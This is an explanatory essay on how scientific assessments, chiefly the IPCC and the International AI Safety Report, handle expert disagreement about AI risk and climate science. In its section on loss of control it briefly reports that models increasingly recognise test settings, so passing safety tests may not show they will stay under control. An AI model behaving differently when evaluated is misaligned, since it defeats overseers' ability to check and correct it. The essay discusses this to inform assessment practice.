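# Scientific consensus on the risks of general-purpose AI and how assessments handle expert disagreement

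## What a scientific assessment is and what AI experts disagree about

A scientific assessment is an organised judgement by a group of experts, made for decision-makers, of what existing research shows and how sure one can be of it. The best-known assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies set up in 1988 and which now has 195 member governments. In November 2023, governments meeting at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, commissioned an assessment of general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the assessment, and his co-authors wrote in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor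 and major". Whether an assessment can be useful despite such disagreement depends on what one expects of it and on what the experts disagree about.

A research paper reports something new, such as an experiment or a proof, and a literature review summarises what many papers have found. In an assessment, experts review the literature and also judge how much confidence the findings deserve. The IPCC (2024), for example, reviews published research and attaches to each finding a term from a fixed scale of certainty, but runs no climate models and takes no measurements. IPBES, the corresponding body for biodiversity, also lets its experts re-analyse existing data and models to answer a specific question, but not carry out new primary research.

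An assessment also has a client, such as a government, that asks for it, helps to set its scope and comments on the drafts, whereas researchers choose the topics of their own reviews. Ash, Blanco and colleagues (2010) argue in *Ecosystems and Human Well-being*, a manual for people who run assessments, that a government can easily ignore a report by experts from another province or country, however thorough the science, but will find it harder to ignore one that it helped to bring about. They want an assessment to be credible, legitimate to its users and relevant to decisions those users face. These aims can conflict, because involving a government makes it harder for that government to disown the result but may make a sceptical scientist trust the result less.

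A scientific assessment does not recommend policies. The IPCC (2024) describes its assessments as "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive". It may project the warming that would follow from different levels of emissions and discuss what a given response would achieve, but it does not tell governments which response to choose. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise makes no specific policy recommendations.

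The restriction is hard to keep. For the IPCC's 2001 report, a group of authors drew a chart known as the burning embers, which used blurred bands of colour to show how the harms of climate change grow with temperature. They meant to let governments decide what level was dangerous. A reviewer for the US government objected that even implying the science could support such a decision came close to prescription, while other reviewers thought the chart understated how soon danger would set in.

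### Three meanings of consensus

When people say that an assessment reports a "consensus", they may mean the state of opinion in a field, the agreement of a panel, or the agreed wording of a text. Rishi Bommasani (2025) uses the first sense in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, where he defines scientific consensus as general agreement among a field's experts, built on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. This kind of agreement can exist without the experts ever meeting, and a survey can measure it.

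The members of a panel, by contrast, reach agreement by talking to one another. *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022), a study of the IPCC, uses Gilbert's distinction between what a group believes as a group and the range of beliefs its members hold. A panel can endorse an estimate that few of its members would have given on their own, just as a hiring committee can settle on a candidate who was no member's first choice. Scientists and government representatives agree on the wording of the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, and De Pryck and Hulme distinguish this from the consensus that emerges among a chapter's authors.

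A panel can agree unanimously on a sentence while disagreeing about the risk it describes. If five of ten members think a disaster likely and five think it remote, all ten can still sign the sentence "experts disagree about how likely this is". Conversely, one delegation can delay a sentence reporting a view that nearly everyone in the field shares. Even an informative sentence can be ambiguous. De Pryck and Hulme point out that people in and around the IPCC are unclear whether its consensus statements give the least that everyone would accept or the full range of expert opinion.

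Bommasani uses the distinction to argue that AI policy lacks an institution for building agreement among researchers. Many people generate evidence about AI, and he regards the International AI Safety Report as the best available synthesis of it. The report can describe agreement that already exists, but when he wrote, before the United Nations had formed its own scientific panel on AI, nobody was working to bring such agreement about. He wanted NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to take on the job. In practice, a panel that sets out only to describe expert opinion may also influence it. For decades the IPCC put climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause, at 1.5 to 4.5°C, and De Pryck and Hulme report that this range "anchored" the scientific terms of the policy debate.

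### Decision rules

When members disagree, a panel needs a decision rule for settling its text. Unanimity is the most demanding rule because every member has to accept the text. Any member can therefore block it, which gives the authors a reason to soften a sentence until nobody objects.

Standards bodies require less agreement for consensus. The directives of ISO/IEC (2026), two organisations that publish international technical standards, define it as general agreement without sustained opposition on a substantial issue from any important part of the interests concerned. Objectors must state their opposition at a minuted meeting and maintain it, and the committee's leaders decide whether they represent an important enough part of those interests. If they do, the leaders must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but if they fail, they can record it and proceed. The objectors may appeal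 but have no veto.

A supermajority rule replaces judgement with a vote count. When an ISO/IEC committee is unsure whether it has consensus on a revised draft, the draft can still move to the next stage if two-thirds of the participating members vote for it. At that stage it again needs two-thirds of their votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If only participating members vote, the limit on opposition is the stricter test. For example, a draft with 28 votes in favour and 12 against fails despite 70 per cent support, because 30 per cent of the votes were against it.

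A panel can also leave disagreements to its chair. The chair of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) has ultimate responsibility for it, and its writers incorporate reviewers' comments where they see fit.

Real panels mix these rules. An ISO/IEC chair who decides that an objection does not count as sustained is in effect making a chair's ruling. The IPCC (1998) requires its members to make their best efforts to reach consensus and, where they cannot, to explain the differing views and record them on request. Some panels print a differing view under the name of the member who holds it, so readers know who disagreed and about what.

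How hard a panel should try to reach agreement is disputed. Critics cited by De Pryck and Hulme say that a panel anxious about its authority will declare agreement too early, and that parliaments and courts command respect with majority decisions. Defenders of consensus answer that a divided panel will look biased, or as if it had not tried hard enough to reconcile its members. They assume that trained people given the same evidence will reach the same conclusion. But in a 2018 experiment that De Pryck and Hulme also cite, similarly qualified groups of experts received identical evidence and came to quite different conclusions. Careful experts can therefore disagree, and a panel has to know what kind of disagreement it is dealing with.

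### Four kinds of disagreement, seen in loss of control

Experts can disagree about facts, about methods and what counts as evidence, about concepts, and about values. They can disagree in all four ways about loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

The factual dispute is the easiest to see. In 2024, Bengio and his co-authors attributed many disagreements about AI risks, including loss of control, to different expectations about how fast capabilities would advance, what society would do to limit the risks, and how well those measures would work. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues still thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Experts can estimate probabilities for such questions, and people will eventually learn whose estimates were closer, though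 perhaps too late for that to help.

Researchers who share a forecast can still disagree about method. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly tell test settings apart from real use. If a model behaves well in every safety test, one evaluator may count this as evidence that it will stay under control, while another may reply that a model able to recognise a test would have passed whether or not it would stay under control. More tests of the same type will not settle the disagreement, because it is about what the tests measure. Other fields have conventions for judging evidence. In public health, Bommasani notes, assessors score it with an established system called GRADE. The International AI Safety Report relies on its writers' own judgement of a source's quality and does not require peer review.

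Experts can also disagree because they define concepts differently. Suppose banks, hospitals and power grids come to depend on AI systems so heavily that switching them off would wreck the economy. No system has resisted human control, and people could still switch them off in principle. One expert might call this loss of control because nobody would actually do so. Another might call it dependence and reserve "loss of control" for systems that actively evade correction. If a panel asks both for the probability of loss of control, they will estimate the probability of different outcomes, even if they expect exactly the same future.

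Suppose everyone accepts the same definition, the same evidence and a one per cent chance of irreversible harm to the whole of humanity. Some will hold that no company may expose humanity to that risk. Others will weigh it against the lives of patients whom faster medical research might save. No measurement can settle this disagreement, because it is about how to weigh harms and benefits and who has the right to take the risk.

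A panel can respond to each of these kinds of disagreement in a different way. It can give a range where the facts are uncertain, state which kinds of evidence it admits, and fix a definition before asking for estimates. On choices about values, it can only set out the options and leave the decision to governments. These kinds of disagreement are not always easy to separate, because an apparently technical decision can involve a value judgement. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered. They had practical reasons, including that other bodies, such as the UN panel, could take up broader concerns. A reader who thinks present discrimination is more urgent than future loss of control may still see the narrower scope as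 a ranking of harms.

### Deep disagreement

Better evidence and clearer definitions may not resolve some disputes. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, the philosopher Robert Fogelin (1985) approaches these disputes by asking what makes ordinary argument possible. He calls an argument normal when the parties share a broad background of beliefs and preferences, most of it unspoken, as well as procedures for resolving their differences. For example, two baseball fans who disagree about which player hit more triples last season can look it up, because both accept the record book.

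Fogelin defines a deep disagreement as one that arises from a clash of "framework propositions", the underlying principles within which people give and weigh reasons. Both parties may be unbiased, consistent and rigorous, and still disagree after they have accepted the same facts and answered every normal criticism. A heated or unresolved disagreement is not necessarily deep, because one party may simply be pig-headed, which an impartial spectator could establish. Fogelin's main example is the American dispute over affirmative action quotas. Opponents assume that only individuals have moral claims, while supporters assume that social groups can have claims against other groups. The two sides could accept every statistic and historical record and still disagree. Fogelin thinks that exposing these hidden assumptions does not help much either, because each belongs to a whole system of mutually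 supporting beliefs and practices.

Fogelin concluded that such disagreements "are not subject to rational resolution". Lugg (1986) objected in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic: No Cause for Alarm*, and Richard Feldman (2005) argued against the conclusion in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*. Larry Wright separates two claims that Fogelin conflates, the modest claim that argument cannot settle some disputes and the radical claim that nothing rational can. Even the modest claim is a problem for a panel, which has little besides argument to work with. Fogelin's examples do not give the radical claim enough support. In the case of quotas, he admits only that he does not see how anyone could settle the dispute, which does not show that nobody could.

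In an ordinary scientific dispute, by contrast, specialists may disagree about an amount for years while agreeing on what they would have to measure. For example, De Pryck and Hulme mention that the IPCC has low confidence in how much thawing permafrost will add to carbon-cycle feedbacks. Much of the factual dispute over loss of control is similar, because many people would change their minds if AI progress stalled for a decade or if a system escaped its operators tomorrow. The dispute over how much risk is acceptable would probably continue in either case.

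The dispute about evidence is the hardest to classify as normal or deep. If one camp admits only observed harms and another also admits reasoning about systems not yet built, each will think the other has set the standard to favor its own conclusions, and no agreed source can settle the question. Even so, the two camps might agree in advance to accept the result of a particular test, which would make the dispute a normal one. Fogelin himself warned that the existence of deep disagreements does not make them common.

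### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to make decisions about AI before experts agree on its risks. AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More research eases the dilemma only if the results arrive before the government decides. Even then, part of the dilemma would remain, because people with the same evidence can disagree about which mistake is worse.

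General-purpose AI is hard to assess partly because it changes so fast. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a looser standard than "reliably", but the February finding was clearly out of date by then. By comparison, the IPCC produced six assessment reports in 37 years, by Bommasani's count.

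Assessors also have few base rates, which are figures for how often something has happened before. An insurer can price car accidents because there have been millions of them, but loss of control to AI has no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Base rates are also lacking for some harms that already occur. Bengio and colleagues find ample documentation that criminals use AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail, but only limited systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

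The companies whose products are being assessed hold some of the information that would fill these gaps. Bommasani observes that researchers submitted more than 25,000 papers to NeurIPS in 2025, yet there was still very little evidence on basic questions such as what people use the leading models for. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies when they report that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. An assessor who has only the published conclusion of such an analysis cannot check it against the underlying usage logs, and the company that decided what to publish has a commercial interest in how governments respond.

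## How the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change agrees its text

The IPCC's subject is easier to assess than general-purpose AI in at least one respect, because most of the evidence is in published papers that anyone can check. The IPCC has also had almost four decades to work out how to handle disagreement. Scientists write its reports but governments have to endorse them, so the procedure has to resolve disputes among scientists and among governments. Roughly speaking, scientists control the long chapters, and governments have a say over every sentence of the short summaries.

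### Outline, authors and reviews

Each assessment consists of three volumes and a synthesis. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate, Working Group II the impacts of climate change and how people can adapt, and Working Group III ways to cut emissions. The IPCC (2013) still uses rules of procedure that set the same steps for each volume.

Invited experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting. Governments, meeting as the Panel, then decide whether to commission the report and settle its scope, outline, schedule and budget. This gives them influence over the contents before anyone writes a chapter, and some have used it to object to terms such as "fossil fuel".

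Governments and observer organisations nominate candidates, and the working group's Bureau selects the authors, who are volunteers. The Bureau is a small group of experts whom governments elect for each assessment cycle, and it may also pick people nobody nominated. It has to aim for a range of scientific views and regions, a balance of men and women, and a mix of IPCC veterans and newcomers.

The latest complete assessment is the sixth, which appeared between 2021 and 2023. By the IPCC's own count, its three main volumes involved the following numbers of people, sources and comments:

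| Volume | Authors and review editors | Works cited | Review comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group I (2021) | 234 | more than 14,000 | 78,007 |
| Working Group II (2022) | 270 | more than 34,000 | 62,418 |
| Working Group III (2022) | 278 | more than 18,000 | 59,212 |

That makes almost 200,000 comments, or about 255 for every author and review editor.

Lead authors drafting a chapter must identify "disparate views for which there is significant scientific or technical support" and give the arguments for them. Jim Skea, who chairs the IPCC, wrote in slides for a conference of ENSSER (2025), a European network of scientists, that authors must also record scientifically valid views they cannot reconcile with the consensus. Consensus here means the view most of the authors share. The authors themselves judge which views are scientifically valid. A chapter usually presents a disagreement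 as a conflict between published findings, so readers seldom learn which of its authors took which side.

Experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts review the second draft for at least eight weeks, and governments then comment once more on the final draft of the summary. Two to four review editors, who have not written or reviewed the chapter, check how its authors deal with the comments. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses. Readers can therefore check whether the authors ignored an objection, though they may have to search through tens of thousands of comments (78,007 for one volume).

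### Line-by-line approval

Working Group I's 2021 volume has more than 2,000 pages. Ministers and their officials are much more likely to read its Summary for Policymakers, so governments argue about the summary. The working group's co-chairs are responsible for drafting it. Delegates then go through the draft at a session that lasts a week or more, with the authors in the room. Each sentence appears on a screen, any government may object or propose other words, and the authors answer. If the discussion stalls, the chair asks the governments concerned to work out wording in a smaller group. A sentence passes when nobody in the room still objects, which is what consensus means at this stage.

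The IPCC calls this procedure "approval" and uses two weaker forms of endorsement for longer texts. Governments "adopt" the longer part of the synthesis report section by section. They "accept" the chapters as a whole, which means they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed each line. The cover of an accepted volume must carry a notice that the working group has "not approved in detail" its contents.

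Governments can delete a finding from the summary, soften it or ask for a different example, as long as the summary doesn't contradict the chapters. The rules call for the chapters' coordinating lead authors to be present to advise on consistency. The consistency requirement works better against false statements than against omissions, because a summary can leave out an awkward finding and still be consistent with the chapter that contains it.

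Lead authors remain responsible for the chapters. After a working group has accepted the chapters, the authors may correct grammar and make small editorial changes. They may make other changes only to keep the chapters consistent with the summary, and they must list those changes in writing. A government can therefore affect a chapter indirectly by changing the summary. When the summary reaches the full Panel, it can note substantial disagreements but cannot reopen the text.

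A government that still objects can have its view recorded. Under the IPCC's principles, a differing view on a scientific matter goes in the scientific document, and one on policy or procedure goes in the report of the session. For its shorter Technical Papers, the IPCC can put such views in a footnote. Governments seldom need these provisions for a summary, because holding out until the others agree to a vaguer sentence is usually more effective.

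Members can disagree even about how to record objections. At the March 2026 session in Bangkok, Germany and Belgium complained that draft minutes did not name the speakers (Templeton and Wilkins, 2026, *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*). Panama wanted names and numbers, while Saudi Arabia opposed counting how many speakers had supported a position, arguing that each member's view has equal weight. Without names or numbers, a reader cannot tell whether one delegation or sixty opposed a proposal.

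Whether anyone objects also depends on who is present. Representatives of 106 of the 195 member countries came to Bangkok. When a session overruns, governments with large delegations and flexible flights can stay longer than others. A session in China in February 2025 overran by more than 30 hours, and Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* reports that many small delegations, especially from island states and the poorest countries, had to leave before the final decisions.

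### Two disputes over summaries

In November 1995, delegates met in Madrid to approve the summary of Working Group I's second assessment. The scientists had concluded that human influence on the climate was beginning to show in temperature records. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted this conclusion, and much of the argument was about the word "appreciable", which the draft used to describe the influence. The delegates eventually replaced it with "discernible" and agreed on this sentence: "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate."

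After the meeting in Madrid, Ben Santer, the climate scientist in charge of the chapter behind that sentence, revised the chapter to take account of the discussion there and of government comments. In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, attacked these revisions in *The Wall Street Journal*. He complained that passages expressing doubt had been cut after the reviewers had seen them, and wrote that he had never witnessed "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". Santer and about forty colleagues replied that the revisions answered comments he was obliged to consider, and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. Santer had dropped a closing summary because no other chapter had one.

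The historian Paul Edwards and the climatologist Stephen Schneider, himself an IPCC author, examined the affair in a 2001 study of peer review at the IPCC. They found that Santer had broken no rule, contrary to Seitz's accusation, but that the rules did not make clear when a review was over. The requirement to list late changes in writing makes such an accusation harder to repeat. The 1995 sentence turned out to be cautious. By 2021 governments had approved one that calls human influence on warming "unequivocal".

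The second dispute arose in April 2014, when Working Group III met in Berlin to approve its part of the fifth assessment. The draft summary grouped countries by the World Bank's income categories to show whose emissions were growing. Much of the recent growth had come from upper-middle-income countries, a category that included China. Several governments objected, and the final summary omitted the figures and text that used these groups. They remained in the longer report, which governments accepted.

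Besides embarrassment, the objectors had reason to oppose a chart that grouped countries by income because, in a document that every government had approved, it could have been used to argue for a new division of duties. The UN climate convention of 1992 gives a group of industrialised countries heavier duties than the rest, and in 2014 governments were negotiating the agreement that they would conclude in Paris the following year. In *Science* that July, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who had all worked on the report, stressed that how such data are presented has political implications. In the same issue, David Victor, who had also worked on the report, and two colleagues argued for taking the categorisation of countries more seriously as a research problem.

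Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who led the chapter on international cooperation, wrote in an open letter to the working group's leaders that governments had agreed on his part of the Summary for Policymakers only after deleting almost three-quarters of the text. He suggested renaming the document the "Summary *by* Policymakers". He blamed the procedure rather than the delegates, who were doing what their governments had sent them to do. The procedure, he argued, asked governments to approve text about negotiations in which they were parties.

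The delegates in Berlin disagreed about what the figures on emissions by income group would be used for. Nobody needed better data, because these emissions are not in doubt in the way that the human influence on climate was in 1995. An approval session can handle such a disagreement only by presenting the facts differently or leaving them out, which is quicker.

### The Himalayan glacier error

Government scrutiny of the summaries does little to improve the accuracy of the chapters. In its 2007 report, Working Group II stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Glaciers that size could not melt so fast. The claim came from a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 *New Scientist* article about one glaciologist's comments. A 1996 study that projected a severe loss of glaciers by 2350 may also have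 contributed to the mistaken date.

Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors left it in. It appeared in one paragraph of a volume of more than 900 pages and not in the summary, so no government had gone over it line by line. In January 2010, after glaciologists had publicized the error, the IPCC acknowledged that the estimate was poorly substantiated and that its authors had not properly applied the panel's standards of evidence.

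The IPCC and the UN Secretary-General then asked the InterAcademy Council, a body representing national academies of science, to review the IPCC's procedures. Its committee, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported at the end of August 2010. It judged that the assessment process had worked well overall but that the IPCC's management had not kept pace with its growth. It recommended an executive committee that would include people from outside the IPCC, a full-time executive director, a term limit of one assessment for senior leaders, and a conflict-of-interest policy.

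The committee proposed that review editors use their authority to make sure that authors answered reviewers' comments and that the report reflected genuine controversies. It also proposed that lead authors document that they had considered the full range of scientific views. It criticised Working Group II for expressing high confidence in statements that were too vague to test or had little evidence behind them. For example, one can be very confident that climate change "could affect" a region's crops, because almost any outcome would be consistent with that statement.

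The IPCC adopted much of this. It set up an Executive Committee, though without outsiders, and a conflict-of-interest policy. Its rules now include a protocol for investigating and correcting errors. In Kampala, the IPCC (2011) also made decisions about how drafts are reviewed and how approval sessions are run. An editor is now more likely to ask about an ignored comment, though there is still no guarantee that an author will take a reviewer's doubt seriously.

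### Calibrated language

The IPCC also changed the fixed vocabulary its authors use to express certainty. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), written by thirteen scientists from the three working groups, separates how sure authors are of a finding from how probable an outcome is. IPCC authors also used it for the sixth assessment.

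To decide how sure they are, authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust. SCNAT's *Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties in the IPCC*, a short account by the Swiss Academy of Sciences, lists what counts here: the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence. Authors then rate the agreement in the literature as low, medium or high. The two ratings together form a grid with nine cells:

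| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | high agreement, limited evidence | high agreement, medium evidence | high agreement, robust evidence |
| **Medium agreement** | medium agreement, limited evidence | medium agreement, medium evidence | medium agreement, robust evidence |
| **Low agreement** | low agreement, limited evidence | low agreement, medium evidence | low agreement, robust evidence |

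Confidence has five levels (very low, low, medium, high and very high) and rises from the bottom left corner of the grid to the top right. The cells do not correspond to fixed levels, so two teams could place a finding in the same cell and still express different confidence in it. For findings in the bottom left corner, authors should normally give the two ratings without a confidence level. They should present findings with low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern, and explain why. Ice-sheet projections are the best-known example of such findings.

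A confidence level is not a probability. In the 2007 assessment, "high confidence" had meant about eight chances in ten of being correct, but the 2010 guidance dropped such numbers. For probabilities, authors use a separate scale:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
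| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The likelihood categories overlap on purpose. An outcome with a probability of 97 per cent is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely". Authors should choose the most precise term that the evidence supports. Unless they state otherwise, a likelihood term also implies high or very high confidence in the finding.

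The guidance warns that teams tend to converge on a view someone has expressed and become overconfident in it, and that they stay too close to the values in earlier reports. One remedy it suggests is for each author to write down an estimate before the discussion starts. The IPCC does not publish these estimates, however, so a reader who sees "medium confidence" cannot tell whether all the authors were moderately sure or half were very sure and half doubtful.

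### Six estimates of climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, has appeared in every assessment, so it shows how the IPCC reports the same uncertain quantity as evidence changes:

| Report | Range | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| 1995 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| 2001 | 1.5–4.5°C (likely) | none |
| 2007 | 2–4.5°C (likely) | 3°C |
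| 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C (likely) | none |
| 2021 | 2.5–4°C (likely) | 3°C |

The 2013 volume, for which Climate Access counts 209 lead authors, gave a less precise estimate of climate sensitivity than the previous one. Studies that inferred the sensitivity from the warming observed so far and the heat absorbed by the oceans often pointed to about 2°C, while the main climate models averaged slightly more than 3°C. The authors could not convincingly explain the gap. They lowered the bottom of the likely range back to 1.5°C and explained in a footnote to the summary that they could give no best estimate because of "a lack of agreement on values across assessed lines of evidence and studies".

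The authors could have averaged the two results and printed 2.5°C, but that figure would have looked like a finding when it only split the difference between two methods that disagreed. Leaving the number out was more honest, but officials who needed a single figure for planning had to choose one themselves. Readers who missed the footnote might also have taken the lower minimum of the range as good news, when the authors had mainly become less sure.

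By 2021 researchers had partly explained the gap. The pattern of ocean warming in recent decades, especially in the Pacific, had held warming down by favouring clouds that reflect sunlight. Researchers do not expect that pattern to last, so estimates from the historical record come out too low. In 2020, Steven Sherwood and 24 colleagues had published a study that combined three lines of evidence: the physical processes that amplify or damp warming, the historical record, and climates of the distant past. They set out how each line limited the possible values and tested how much the result depended on their assumptions.

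The 2021 report followed a similar approach and no longer used the spread of climate models as direct evidence for climate sensitivity. Several of the newest models had sensitivities above 5°C, which other evidence made hard to believe. The report gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range half as wide as in 2013. Its very likely range ran from 2°C, with high confidence, to 5°C, with only medium confidence, because the evidence ruled out low values more firmly than high ones.

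Later research resolved the disagreement, which more discussion in 2013 could not have done. The 2013 report had described the conflict between methods precisely enough for other researchers to know what needed explaining.

### How readers understand the words

Calibrated language helps only if readers understand it as intended. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu, with Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por, asked volunteers to read sentences from the 2007 assessment and estimate the probabilities they were meant to convey. The estimates were much less extreme than the official definitions. Readers took "very likely", then defined as more than 90 per cent, to mean a considerably lower probability, and "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than its definition. Giving readers the table of definitions did not solve the problem, but they came closer to the intended meaning when the number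 stood next to the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

Budescu, Por, Broomell and Michael Smithson repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages and published the results in 2014. People again read the terms as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, but less so when the sentence included numbers. The consistency across languages suggests that better translation alone would not correct the misreading.

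These readers were members of the public, whereas a climate ministry has staff who know the scale. But the summaries also reach journalists, courts and voters, and the IPCC still prints the percentages mostly in a footnote. If people read "very likely" as "probably", they will think a strong finding is weaker than its authors agreed it was.

### The seventh assessment

Since 2024, the hardest disagreement at the IPCC has been about when to publish its next reports. The seventh assessment began in July 2023, and governments agreed in January 2024 to publish its synthesis in 2029 (Keating, 2026), but they have not agreed when the three main volumes should appear. Many countries want them in time for the second global stocktake, a review of the world's progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a UN summit in late 2028. Others want at least one volume to come later. India, Kenya, Russia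 and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal in this group, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa. That session was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable.

Those who want later dates argue that developing countries need more time to review and approve the drafts. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, adds that the IPCC authors started work only after they were selected in August 2025, and that critics think building the schedule around the stocktake politicises the science. But a climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty" because island states need the findings to protect lives.

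By the end of the Addis Ababa session, delegates had narrowed the choice to four schedules, whose dates Bomzan lists. All four would deliver the volume on physical science by May 2028. Two would deliver the volumes on impacts and mitigation by October 2028, one would delay the mitigation volume until February 2029, and one would delay both until later in 2029. The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even on the fastest schedule these two volumes would arrive too late for it and could inform only the political negotiations at the end.

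Governments may be able to settle a dispute over a publication date by vote. When they cannot reach consensus on a procedural issue, the IPCC's principles refer them to the regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, one of its two parent bodies, and those regulations allow votes. A publication date seems to be more a matter of procedure than of science. But a majority that imposed a schedule would still need the minority to approve the summaries line by line.

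The dispute has spread to funding, because some countries object to budgets that seem to assume a particular timetable. The IPCC's trust fund was already spending more than it received when *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), a presidential memorandum dated 7 January and published in the Federal Register, ordered US agencies to stop taking part in or supporting 66 bodies, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention. By March, Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) described the budget as under significant pressure after the withdrawal.

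American scientists can still take part. Observer organisations may nominate authors, and USAA-IPCC, an alliance of US universities, nominates US experts this way. The universities can replace the government in nominating experts, but not in approving a summary. Without the United States, the approval session has one fewer possible objector, but no American administration will have endorsed the wording. A later government could return, because participation is open to every UN member.

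In November 2026, scientists working on the new reports warned about the funding and the timetable in an open letter (Berwyn, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*, 2026). Governments met again online in the first days of December and agreed on a partial budget for 2027. Skea called it a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting. More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand that poor connections and unreliable electricity would make attending hard, and a negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten managed to. Governments deferred the decision on the timetable to a session in Singapore in March 2027, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Skea had said in April that all three volumes could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the dates before the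 end of 2026.

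## The West Antarctic ice sheet: what the IPCC did when its authors could not agree on a number

For the 2007 assessment, the IPCC's scientists could not agree on how fast the ice sheets of Antarctica and Greenland would flow into the sea. They still published a range for sea-level rise, but it left out future changes in that flow.

### An ice sheet with its base below sea level

The West Antarctic ice sheet is about 3,000 metres thick and holds enough ice to raise the world's seas by roughly five metres. Glaciologists consider it the biggest source of uncertainty in sea-level projections because its base lies below sea level (Pelto 2009, *Is Pine Island Glacier the Weak Underbelly*). Where the bed slopes down inland, a retreating glacier ends up in deeper water. The ice meeting the sea there is thicker and flows out faster, so the retreat can sustain itself.

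Floating ice shelves along the coast slow this process by holding back the glaciers behind them, an effect called buttressing. In early 2002 a large section of the Larsen B shelf, on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within about five weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. The ice-sheet models of the time could not reproduce the break-up or the loss of buttressing. In *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) still rank buttressing as the main uncertainty in how Antarctic ice will move this century.

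A "collapse" of the ice sheet, meaning its rapid loss, would take hundreds of years even at the fastest conceivable rate. An assessment that looks ahead to 2100 therefore has to estimate how much of the loss could happen by then and how likely that is.

### The 2007 range

In 2001 the IPCC expected the West Antarctic ice sheet to remain stable until 2100 and gave a very uncertain figure for how fast it could disintegrate after that. Later observations showed parts of it changing much faster than the models simulated. Some experts dismissed this as a decade of noise in a process that takes thousands of years, but many others began to reconsider the ice sheet's future.

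In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues draw on interviews with scientists involved in the assessment to describe the choices its authors had. They could have used the existing models and warned readers about their flaws. They considered publishing several rough estimates side by side, but the research behind these was only just emerging and had not yet been peer reviewed. They also considered calling their total a probable lower bound. In the end they added up what they could calculate reasonably well, which was the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of mountain glaciers and of the ice sheets' surfaces. For the flow of the ice sheets, they assumed that the rate observed from 1993 to 2003 would continue.

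The IPCC (2007) projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 cm by the last decade of the century, across six scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. In the table heading, it called this a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". In the full report, the IPCC also tried two other assumptions. If the recent acceleration of the ice faded, the rise would be 2 cm smaller. If the extra flow grew in proportion to global warming, the top of the range would be 10 to 20 cm higher. The IPCC wrote that it could not assess how likely any of these possibilities was, yet the table used only the assumption of constant flow.

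The new range was narrower than the 2001 report's range of 9 to 88 cm, and its upper end was lower, even though scientists had become less sure about the ice. According to a footnote in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, the two reports would have had similar ranges if they had treated uncertainty the same way. Someone who compared only the headline figures would have concluded that the worst case had improved.

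### Why the authors could not agree

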